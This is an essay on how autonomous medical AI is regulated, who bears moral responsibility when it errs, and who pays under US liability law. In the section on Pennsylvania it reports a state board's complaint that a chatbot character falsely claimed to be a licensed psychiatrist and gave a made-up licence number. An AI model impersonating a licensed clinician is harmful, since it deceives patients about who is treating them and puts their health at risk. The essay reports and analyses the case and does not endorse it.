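The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has lobbied for this since 2024, argues that a study done before launch tests only one version of a product at one moment, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. That is true, but the first patients would bear the extra risk, since the failures would turn up in their consultations. Lenz adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past and may need new legal powers to do it.

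None of this is policy yet. The FDA says its document is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be years away. The law firm also notes that the FDA has not explained which functions count as devices, which is the point in dispute with Doctronic.

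The FDA has also started something like a sandbox. In its TEMPO pilot, it intends not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, for selected companies whose devices help people manage chronic diseases. It announced the first participant on 22 July, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that two of the four companies now taking part use generative AI, and that all four must report data on how their devices perform in use. One of those two, Cadence Solutions, helps physicians and nurses adjust blood-pressure drugs, so its tool looks more like decision support than an autonomous system.

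The FDA has also cleared at least one product built around a language model. Innolitics describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, used under a clinician's supervision. This clearance is hard to reconcile with the agency's statement that it has authorised no chatbots, unless it meant chatbots that generate their own recommendations.

### Doctors and businesses reply

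The American Medical Association responded to the FDA by calling for risk-based oversight. On 13 October it had also released a framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Its central principle, quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework assigns accountability according to each party's control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

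The idea that software can gain authority through evidence does not fit easily with the AMA's other positions. In June the AMA adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. In November it added that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). If evidence can give software authority, enough of it should at some point allow the software to decide a simple case alone, but the June policy appears to rule that out however good the evidence is.

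Business groups worry more about delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis grid but warns that a badly calibrated version could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, told AP that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest here, as do the companies the Chamber represents, but neither interest is evidence of whether the software is safe.

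### Could software hold a medical licence?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah has already given a medical licence to something "that is not human", whatever people call it. He and his co-authors would make the licence explicit and much harder to get. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the university, sets out their plan. An AI system would pass national exams and then work under supervision in accredited health systems, much as new doctors do in residency. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. It would retake the exams every year. A board would hear complaints and could order changes, put the system on probation or revoke its licence. The board would also keep a public record of the systems it had disciplined.

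Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar scheme in *JAMA* in April 2026. The software would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. Its licence would last a year or two and cover one kind of setting. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. A licensed AI there might take histories and recommend next steps "but not prescribe without a clinician", which is less than Utah already allows. Bergman wants Congress to create a federal office whose certification would bind the states, while Bressman would accept either a new office or the FDA.

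Exams can be used to assess software, but they reveal less about it than about a person. A medical examiner can assume that a human candidate will notice when a patient is a child. Software can outperform that candidate on pharmacology questions and still miss something that obvious. However, software can be tested on far more cases. A regulator could require a test of 10,000 cases after every software update, which would be impossible to do with a doctor every time she read a new journal article.

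The supervised stage of medical licensing, such as a doctor's residency, carries over best to software, and Utah already uses one. But a company can replace its model overnight, so a licensing board would have to decide how large a change makes the software a new candidate. Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would address a version of this problem by letting the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

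Suspension might work better on software than on people because one order could stop every copy at once, but that order would also cut off all the system's patients. A board that suspends a doctor with 2,000 patients can expect her colleagues to take them on. If a system had 200,000 patients in counties with few doctors, the board might well hesitate to suspend it, and the company would know that.

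Doctors are careful long before any disciplinary hearing because they fear losing their income and reputation. Software has no livelihood to lose and feels no shame. The company that sells it can lose money, but it can treat a suspension as a business cost and weigh it against the revenue from approving more prescriptions.

A doctor's conscience is harder to replace, because a licence for software would not, by itself, put anyone in a position to refuse an instruction. If a manager told a doctor to approve more renewals, she could refuse, and her licence gives her a reason to, since she would answer personally for the bad ones. Software tuned to approve more, as Oskowitz has suggested, would do so. Many doctors do give in to pressure from employers, however, and shame leads some to hide their mistakes, which a complete log would make harder.

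Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" in an editorial published with it, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They like its flexibility, but they think some central regulation would still be necessary and doubt whether anyone yet has the expertise to run such a board. They also say the proposal leaves open who would take responsibility for the AI's decisions. The AMA's November policy may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because Bressman and his co-authors also use nurse practitioners and physician assistants as models, and both are licensed without being physicians.

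### States that forbid or penalise

AP reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Other states have taken the opposite approach.

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, whose users chat with invented characters. The board alleges that one of them, "Emilie", claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and offered to do psychiatric assessments. The law firm Holland & Knight says this is the first time a state medical board has accused a chatbot of practising medicine without authorisation. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers.

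The fake licence number makes the case fairly easy. Doctronic does not pretend to be a human doctor. But Holland & Knight note that in many states merely offering a diagnosis or recommending treatment can count as practising medicine, and a board that relied on that rule could pursue much more careful companies.

California has tried both approaches. AB 489, in force since January 2026, targets chatbots that impersonate licensed health professionals. Such a rule covers "Emilie" but not a program that does a doctor's work without claiming to be a doctor. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a licence and so seems to forbid in California what Utah is testing.

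A 2025 Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but forbids AI to conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada also adopted restrictions that year, and Holland & Knight counts five more states that banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans are simple to understand, but a company cannot gain an exemption by showing that its product performs well.

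### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law also separates devices from prescribers. Diagnostic or treatment software sold in the European Union needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must first assess all but the lowest-risk software, and the scrutiny increases with the harm a wrong output could cause. ChestLink, the chest X-ray system, has such a certificate. The EU's AI Act will also require that humans be able to oversee and override such devices. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates devices and still accepts CE marks. Certification does not give software the right to prescribe. EU law defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession, and in the UK only certain registered professionals may prescribe. Even if a European version of Nolla got its acne-scoring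 software certified, it could still need a person to prescribe the cream.

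## Is anyone morally responsible when no clinician decided?

A regulator can allow a clinic to use an autonomous system without settling who deserves blame when the system makes a mistake. Suppose a woman goes to a clinic about a mole on her back. Under the clinic's procedure, a nurse photographs it, software classifies it as harmless, and the woman goes home without a dermatologist's opinion. The mole is a melanoma, and by the time a doctor finds it eight months later, it has spread.

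Philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible, which Habli and colleagues trace to Aristotle. Under the control condition, the person must have had control over what she did, unless she lost it through her own recklessness. A surgeon who turns up drunk, for example, has no excuse even if he could no longer control his hands. Under the knowledge condition, the person must have understood well enough what she was doing and its likely consequences, unless her ignorance came from her own negligence.

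### Who could be responsible for the missed melanoma?

The developers chose the training photographs, the design and perhaps the cut-off, so they had a good deal of control over how often the software misses a melanoma. But they had no control over its score for this photograph, and could not have known beforehand that it would get this mole wrong. They may not be able to explain the mistake afterwards either, because the software is a neural network, which learns from examples, and nobody can simply read the reason for a score from the numbers inside it.

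The clinic decided to use the software and to let patients go home without seeing a dermatologist. It could have decided otherwise, and it knew the miss rate or could have asked for it. But nobody there could understand how the software scored the mole.

The regulator could have kept the software off the market or attached conditions to its use. It knew what the company's studies showed, but it knew much less than the clinic did about the clinic's cameras, staff and patients.

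The patient has less control and knowledge than anyone else involved. She could perhaps have gone elsewhere, if she could afford it and knew that no doctor would look at the photograph. Agreeing to a test does not make her responsible for a wrong result, although she might share responsibility if she knowingly gave false answers about her symptoms.

That leaves the software, which produced the wrong answer. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and that AI does none of these. They add that more data or better designs would not change this. Even if they are wrong about that, the mole software is not morally responsible, because it does not understand that melanoma harms people.

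Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral responsibility for a clinical AI system's decisions. Their example is AI Clinician, an experimental decision-support system that recommends treatment for sepsis. A doctor controls whether to follow its recommendation, but not how it interprets the data. The system might base a recommendation on a wildly abnormal blood result that a doctor would dismiss as a laboratory error. It also doesn't account for the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend a sudden change of dose that doctors would usually avoid. The knowledge condition is also hard to meet, because doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis and their views keep changing.

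In the melanoma case, no doctor made the final choice. Nobody fully met the two conditions for moral responsibility for the wrong diagnosis, but several people met them for decisions that led to it.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will cause harms for which nobody can fairly take responsibility. His argument has five premises:

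1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect and so passes control from the maker to the operator. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. Makers of learning machines cannot fully predict what the machines will do or inspect what they have learned. A machine that keeps learning in use must also make mistakes in order to improve.
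4. People often cannot supervise these machines, because the machines work too fast or in places with no expert.
5. Society will not give the machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible for some of the harm, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung-cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check each result would make the program pointless, since a clinic with a pathologist would not need it. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. He thinks the programmer is not responsible for them, provided everyone clearly knows the program's limitations beforehand.

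This example causes trouble for Matthias's argument. The program could stop learning before its first patient and the case would be much the same, so learning during use is not essential to it. More importantly, if everyone knows the program's limitations, whoever puts it into use has accepted them. Matthias comes close to saying this in a footnote, where he writes that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to be greater. But a clinic bought the mole software, and particular people there approved the purchase.

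Matthias also argues that error rates do not settle who is responsible, because a statistic cannot guarantee that a machine will get any one case right. That is true, but the clinic decided to accept a rate of error across many cases, and it could know that rate.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should stand trial if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He considers three candidates:

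- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commanding officer sent the weapon into battle, but if it really chooses its own targets, the officer did not control the choice.
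- The machine cannot be responsible unless people can punish it, and they cannot punish something that does not suffer.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that no one can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, and concludes that using them would be unethical.

Sparrow's demand for a responsible person rests on respect for the dead and their relatives, and seems at least as reasonable in medicine, where the clinic has promised to help. His reason for excusing the commander applies less well there, because it depends on the weapon having something like its own goals and reasons. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The mole software is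 unpredictable in this way and has no goals, so by Sparrow's reasoning the people who put it into use are responsible for the risk they took.

Refusing to use the software also has different consequences from refusing to use a weapon. Patients might wait months for a dermatologist, and some melanomas would spread in the meantime.

### The desire to punish someone

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates the need to compensate victims from the desire to punish wrongdoers. He thinks the law can find ways to pay victims even when nobody was at fault. Punishment is harder, and his argument about it goes in six steps:

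1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to do so.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. People will therefore want to blame the robots, or those who made them.
4. In many cases neither will deserve it.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a "retribution gap".
6. The growing use of robots will therefore create such gaps.

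Danaher supports the first step with psychological research. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules even when punishing leaves the punishers worse off. They also tend to match the punishment to what the offender deserves, including when they say they care more about deterrence.

For the fourth step, he holds that people deserve this kind of blame only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. He also points out that large teams build complex robots, so even if each member deserves a little blame, the total may seem far too small for a death.

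Danaher worries that if people cannot find anyone who deserves punishment, they may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law, though he does not oppose autonomous robots. Manufacturers could also make their products look human to draw blame away from themselves, since in one study he cites, people held robots less responsible the less human they looked. A medical chatbot with a name and a kind manner would draw blame away from its maker better than X-ray software would.

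*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) responds by questioning the intuitions behind the desire to punish. A debunking argument is an attempt to show that people hold a belief for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. If the argument works, people may still want to punish someone for the missed melanoma, but the strength of that desire is poor evidence that anyone deserves punishment. Danaher's practical worry would remain, because angry people can scapegoat someone even if their intuitions are unsound.

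### A careless clinic and a careful one

Whether anyone deserves blame for the missed melanoma depends heavily on what the clinic did before the woman arrived.

Suppose the clinic used the software with a cheap camera that the maker had never tested, and its managers ignored two letters from family doctors whose patients the software had wrongly cleared. The managers controlled the choice of camera and could have learned about the problem by reading their post. Their ignorance came from negligence, so it does not excuse them. This case has no responsibility gap, though it may take some work to find out which managers were at fault.

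Now suppose the clinic was careful. It tested the software with its own camera and patients, and found that the software caught 95% of melanomas, about as many as the clinic's dermatologists did. It also regularly re-examined a sample of the patients the software had cleared. The software missed the woman's melanoma even though nobody had neglected anything.

A careful dermatologist could have examined the mole properly, followed the guidelines and still made the same mistake, as most competent colleagues would have. She would not deserve blame, and medicine has always had errors like this, so the absence of blame at the careful clinic is not new. Matthias himself accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. He gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay.

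The clinic chose how many melanomas to miss, which is new. Suppose 10,000 people a year come to it with moles, and 200 of them have melanoma. At the clinic's cut-off, the software catches 95% of the melanomas and misses ten. A lower cut-off might catch 98% and miss only four, but it would also send more healthy people to the dermatologists and lengthen the wait for everyone. A dermatologist doesn't choose her miss rate and may never learn what it is. The clinic had the figures and could have picked another cut-off, so it met the control and knowledge conditions for its miss rate better than most doctors meet them for theirs.

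The clinic may well have chosen the right rate, but it is still responsible for that choice, so the woman can reasonably ask the clinic to defend it.

### Is there really a gap, and does it matter?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no gap in moral responsibility because responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, reports two reasons for this view. First, people who use AI help cause the outcome, and they should consider the AI's opacity before using it. Second, human decisions can be opaque too, for instance when a doctor has a bias she is unaware of, yet people still hold doctors responsible.

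This works well for the careless clinic, which never considered what it did not know about the software. The careful clinic did consider it, and reasonably went ahead. Tigard's reasons show that the careful clinic should answer for the result, but not that anyone there deserves blame, which is what Matthias and Danaher say is missing. The comparison with a biased doctor is also limited, because she can think again when a colleague challenges her about a patient. The clinic's staff can overrule the software's score, but they cannot ask it to reconsider its reasons in the same way.

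The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that the gaps need not be a problem. His view has some merit in the case of the careful clinic. Suppose the software misses no more melanomas than dermatologists do, patients get faster care, and those it harms receive treatment and money. It is then unclear what blame would add.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that nobody who understands the two words can be indifferent to a responsibility gap, any more than to a calamity. This may be right about the words, but it does not settle much, because someone who agrees with Königs could call the careful clinic's error a misfortune instead of a gap. Königs's view would be dangerous, however, if people applied it to the careless clinic. If they got used to treating machine errors as bad luck, managers who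 ignored warnings would find it easier to escape blame.

### Many hands and institutions

Even when people have behaved badly, it can be hard to work out who did what. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, lists the people who might contribute to a self-driving car's crash: software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the car's user. A similar list for the mole software would add the people who labelled its training photographs and the managers who bought it. Each person may have made only a small contribution and can point to somebody else's.

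When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to identify who is responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It can arise without AI, as when a hospital loses a test result between three departments. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, more complex technology can make those responsible harder to identify.

Not knowing who controlled a decision is a different problem from nobody having controlled it, because an investigation might solve the first but not the second. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a related change in vocabulary, replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

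One response to the problem of many hands is to hold the institution responsible. A clinic can combine information that no single employee has in full, discuss it in a committee, adopt a policy and change the policy when it fails. It can also answer for a decision after the people who made it have left. In this sense, the clinic can meet the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility for its use of the software, even if no individual there fully meets them.

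Danaher considers a version of this based on military command, in which a company's senior managers accept responsibility for what its robots do. If they know the rule in advance, they have a reason to be careful, and it seems fairer to blame them when something goes wrong. But he warns that such a rule can go too far. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops committed, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Too strict a rule could also discourage companies from developing machines that would save lives.

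The same caution applies to the careful clinic. Its directors should answer for the miss rate they accepted, but punishing them for a reasonable choice would be unjust. The careless clinic's directors have no such defence if they knew about the warnings or should have. Blaming the institution should not excuse individual managers either. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public was not satisfied with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished too.

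### Answering for harm without being to blame

Kiener thinks AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. He argues that people can be answerable for harm that was not their fault if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it.

His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own does not deserve blame, but he had an obligation to avoid hitting people, and the child's parents can expect him to explain what happened. Giubilini contrasts this with another of Kiener's examples, in which someone opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected to be behind it. That person had no obligation to guard against breaking vases and, according to Kiener, owes no explanation.

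Kiener's argument starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do something they had reason to do, the reason remains and they should do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today might take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing includes acknowledging his part in the death and showing the parents that he takes it seriously. If he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again.

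Involving more people does not reduce this duty. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. Those who played a larger part may have a stronger duty to answer, but answerability does not come in degrees. Everyone who contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against it is answerable.

On this account, the developers, the regulator and the careful clinic could all owe the woman an answer, but their answers may not help her much. A tester can tell her how he checked the camera, and an engineer can describe the training data, but neither can explain the whole decision to send her home. Kiener accepts that so much responsibility is difficult to deal with in practice.

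David Shoemaker disagrees with this account. He thinks the lorry driver is not answerable for the child's death, because it does not reflect the driver's judgement. The driver did not endorse any reason for hitting the child and has no grounds to drive differently in future. This objection applies less to the clinic, which judged that the software's benefits justified a known number of missed melanomas and may still think so after learning about the woman. Her injury therefore reflects the clinic's judgement, so the clinic is probably answerable even on Shoemaker's stricter view.

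#### Does this apply when no doctor makes the final decision?

Giubilini applies Kiener's account to a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis of skin cancer that turns out to be wrong. The doctor had a professional obligation to protect the patient and contributed to the harm by using the software. She therefore owes an explanation, even if she is not to blame. A good explanation might be that the software is better at diagnosis than she is.

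He sets aside cases in which the software makes the final decision, though he thinks his points plausibly apply to a health system that uses such software, and most of them do. A health system is obliged to protect its patients, and it contributes to the harm when it uses software in place of a dermatologist. It can also give the same explanation as the doctor if it has compared the software with the care that patients would otherwise receive.

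But the doctor in Giubilini's example still makes a decision about each patient. She might notice something unusual about a mole and ignore the software. The clinic made one decision for all its patients, so it can explain why it trusted the software in general. It can't give anyone's reasons for trusting it about this woman, because nobody considered that question.

Giubilini reports an objection from Lang and colleagues that following the best available standard of care does not prove that the standard is good enough. An individual doctor can often reply that other people set the standard. The careful clinic cannot fully rely on this reply, because it helped set the standard when it accepted the software's miss rate.

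#### Agreeing to answer in advance

Someone could also agree to take responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the actions of military robots. A clinic could ask its medical director to do the same for its software. Lang and colleagues prefer a shared version, in which people with a stake in the system take responsibility together.

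At the careful clinic, a named director would solve much of the problem of many hands, since the woman would know whom to ask. The director would have a duty to find out what happened and explain it. But if nobody did anything wrong, agreeing to take the blame would not make the director blameworthy.

At the careless clinic, the arrangement could make things worse, because the managers who ignored the letters might be happy to let the director take the blame. Her promise should therefore add to their responsibility, not replace it. She would also need the power to stop the clinic from using the software. Otherwise she would be answering for a decision she could not change. A shared promise avoids putting all the responsibility on one person, but it may leave the patient with the same long list of people to contact.

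### Compensation without an answer

Suppose the careful clinic's insurer pays the woman in full, but nobody can answer for the decision to send her home. The money may matter more to her than anything anyone could say, but she would not learn who was responsible or what their reasons were, which Sparrow thinks the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know.

The clinic expected to miss about ten melanomas a year, and it accepted this so that thousands of other patients would not have to wait for a dermatologist. The woman might find this reasonable, or she might think the clinic should have referred more people. But she cannot accept or challenge the decision if nobody explains it to her.

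Kiener argues that a right to an answer also changes the relationship between the people involved. The accident harms one side far more than the other, and the right to demand an explanation gives something back to the person harmed. An insurer's payment does not do this if everyone behind the decision can treat her injury as no concern of theirs.

Other patients would also lose out if nobody had to explain an error. Explaining it requires finding out how it happened, which might reveal that the camera had started to lose focus or that the software was worse at judging moles on the back. If the insurer simply pays for each missed melanoma as an expected cost, nobody has to investigate, and the clinic may not notice when misses rise from ten a year to fifteen.

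## Who pays when the machine harms a patient?

A liability insurer normally pays only when its customer is legally liable, so an injured patient usually has to show that somebody was careless or sold a defective product. Suppose a clinic photographs the eyes of a man with diabetes once a year, and software reads the photographs. The software catches 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy, about the same as IDx-DR in its trial, and its label states that rate. It therefore misses about 130 of every 1,000 people who have the disease. Most of them will probably come to no harm before next year's exam, but this man's disease progresses unusually fast, and he is blind eight months after the software wrongly clears him.

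Suppose the photographs were sharp, the staff had the right training and the software ran as its maker intended. In the United States, the man could sue his doctor, the clinic or the maker, and he would have to prove something different against each.

He must prove causation against each defendant, meaning that he would have kept his sight if that defendant had done what the law required. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is often hard in medicine, because the patient was already ill. Early treatment for retinopathy often works, so he may be able to prove it. But suppose his disease was so advanced that treatment would have saved the sight of only 40 in 100 patients like him. He would get nothing under the traditional rule, because treatment would probably have failed. Many US states, as well as France and Italy, allow a claim for "loss of chance"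 instead, and he might then recover 40% of the full amount. He would still need to show that somebody was at fault.

### The doctor who never saw the photographs

A malpractice claim requires a duty of care, a failure to meet the professional standard, and harm caused by that failure. According to Wei and colleagues, the usual standard is what a conscientious average doctor would have done in the same situation. Such a doctor would probably have ordered the exam and trusted the result, as she would a laboratory's blood test. The clinic bought the software because few family doctors can grade a retinal photograph.

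So the man's doctor owed him a duty and probably fulfilled it. Malpractice law examines how a professional used her judgement, and nobody used any judgement about his photographs. He would have a better case if he had told her his vision was blurred and she had dismissed it because the software had cleared him, since that would be an ordinary claim about ignoring a symptom.

Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI. This would protect doctors who use an authorised system sensibly, but a doctor who never offered one might eventually look careless.

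Malpractice law works oddly even when a doctor reviews the software's answer. Wei and colleagues model a doctor who cares only about her own liability and cannot tell which of the software's answers are wrong. In a slightly simplified version of their model, *p* is the probability that the software is right, *L* is the cost to her of being solely liable, and *S* is her smaller share of the cost when she and the software are both wrong.

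- If she agrees with the software, her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *S*.
- If she overrules it, her expected cost is *p* × *L*.

Agreeing is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *L*). If sole liability (*L*) would cost her $1 million and her share (*S*) would be $250,000, it is cheaper to agree with any system that is right more than 20% of the time. Even if her share were the full $1 million, the threshold would be only 50%. The assumption that she cannot spot errors is too pessimistic for an eye specialist but about right for a family doctor looking at a retinal photograph.

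Wei and colleagues observe that patients who find it too hard to prove a product defective may sue the doctor instead. Patients lose much of that fallback when the system is autonomous.

### The clinic that bought the software

An employer normally pays for its employees' negligence. If no employee was negligent, the man has to argue that the clinic itself was, which lawyers call corporate negligence. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a hospital must keep its premises and equipment safe, choose competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. Not every state recognises this kind of claim, and because courts developed it for hospitals, it might not cover a small family practice.

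The duties about equipment and rules fit autonomous software quite well. A clinic could breach them by using a camera the maker had not approved, by ignoring complaints about missed cases, or by having no system for calling patients back after a year. Glenn Cohen, the Harvard law professor who examined Utah's pilot, suggested to Law360 that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly.

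But this clinic did none of those things. The man would have to argue that the clinic was negligent in choosing software that misses 13% of cases, and the clinic would reply that the FDA had authorised the software and that many patients never see an eye specialist. He might still win if a clearly better product was available at a similar price and the clinic never compared the two.

California is making it harder for defendants to shift blame to others. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) says the state's new laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, answerable for how AI behaves in clinical care. According to a California Legislature analysis, a bill called AB 2575 would prevent a company or hospital that developed, modified or used the AI from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it. Without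 such a rule, the maker of the eye software could blame the family doctor for not questioning a result she had no means of checking.

### The company that made it

Product liability looks more promising because it is strict, which means the man does not have to show that the company was careless. He must still show that it sold a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused his injury.

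The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains that many courts did not count software as a product because they limited product liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs. They treated software as a service, or worried that strict liability for its content would punish the spread of ideas, which the First Amendment protects. More recently, some courts have accepted that software can be a product if a company designs it, sells it to a mass market and controls the feature that allegedly caused the harm.

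In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a child, a federal district court allowed claims about the chatbot's design, such as its alleged lack of age checks, but dismissed claims about what the chatbot had said. It also allowed claims against Google as a component maker, because the chatbot allegedly ran on Google's language model. The eye software would probably count as a product under this approach, since the man objects to how it classifies photographs and not to any idea it expressed. Someone who stayed at home with chest pain on a general chatbot's advice would have a harder time bringing such a claim, because the chatbot's words caused the harm.

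#### Is a known miss rate a defect?

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design, as a cracked bottle does. Every copy of the software is the same, so to prove this kind of defect the man would need to show something like a corrupted update, and there was none.

Under one test, set out in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The patient's expert could propose a lower cut-off. Suppose that 5,000 people have the exam and 1,000 of them have the disease. A lower cut-off might catch 95% of those cases instead of 87%, so 80 fewer would be missed. If it also reduced the share of healthy people correctly cleared from 90% to 75%, another 600 healthy people would see a specialist unnecessarily.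 A jury might well think that finding 80 more sick people justified 600 harmless eye exams. The company would answer that longer queues would delay treatment for patients who need it.

The *Restatement* proposes a much tougher test for prescription drugs and devices. Their design is defective only if no reasonable health-care provider would prescribe them to any group of patients. Some courts have declined to adopt this test, but where it applies, the man would almost certainly lose.

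The remaining kind of defect is an inadequate warning, and here the absence of a clinician might help him.

### Warnings with no doctor to read them

The maker's label gave the 87% figure, but the man never saw it. This would not normally matter, because under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device fulfils its duty to warn by telling the doctor, who can weigh the risks for each patient and explain them.

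The rule that a manufacturer need only warn the doctor makes little sense if no doctor weighs the risk for the patient. In 1963 Glynn Davis received an oral polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in Montana and became paralysed. A federal appeals court held in *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968) that the manufacturer had to ensure that the warning reached people like him, because nobody at the clinic had weighed the risk for each person. The *Restatement* has a similar exception when the manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that health-care providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

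The man can argue that his eye exam was much like Davis's vaccination. A staff member took the photographs, the software read them and nobody considered his individual risk. The company can reply that his family doctor ordered the exam and could have explained its limits. That reply is weaker for an app like Nolla's once it prescribes without prior review, because the supervising physician may never learn that the patient exists.

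Even if the man wins this point, he must show that a warning would have changed what he did. Perhaps he would have paid for a specialist if he had known that the software misses 13 in every 100 people with the disease. If the company printed that figure on every result, patients would benefit, but the next person to go blind could not sue over the lack of a warning.

### When federal approval blocks the claim

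The maker may have a defence, called pre-emption, that stops some of these claims before a jury hears them. Federal law can displace conflicting state law, including the state law under which patients sue.

The leading case concerns a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery in 1996. The FDA had put the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Riegel could not sue the maker under state law for a design or label that the FDA had approved as safe and effective. Letting a jury demand a safer catheter would in effect add a state requirement to the federal one. A patient can still bring a "parallel" claim, alleging that the company broke the FDA's own requirements. That would not help the man, because the software he is complaining about met them.

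Most devices reach the market through an easier process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this process generally leaves patients free to sue, because it concerns equivalence more than safety. The FDA authorised IDx-DR through a third process, called De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and attached special conditions on matters such as clinical testing and labelling. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such conditions block lawsuits. They are more specific to the device than the general rules in *Lohr*, so the company has an arguable defence, but a less certain one than the catheter's maker had.

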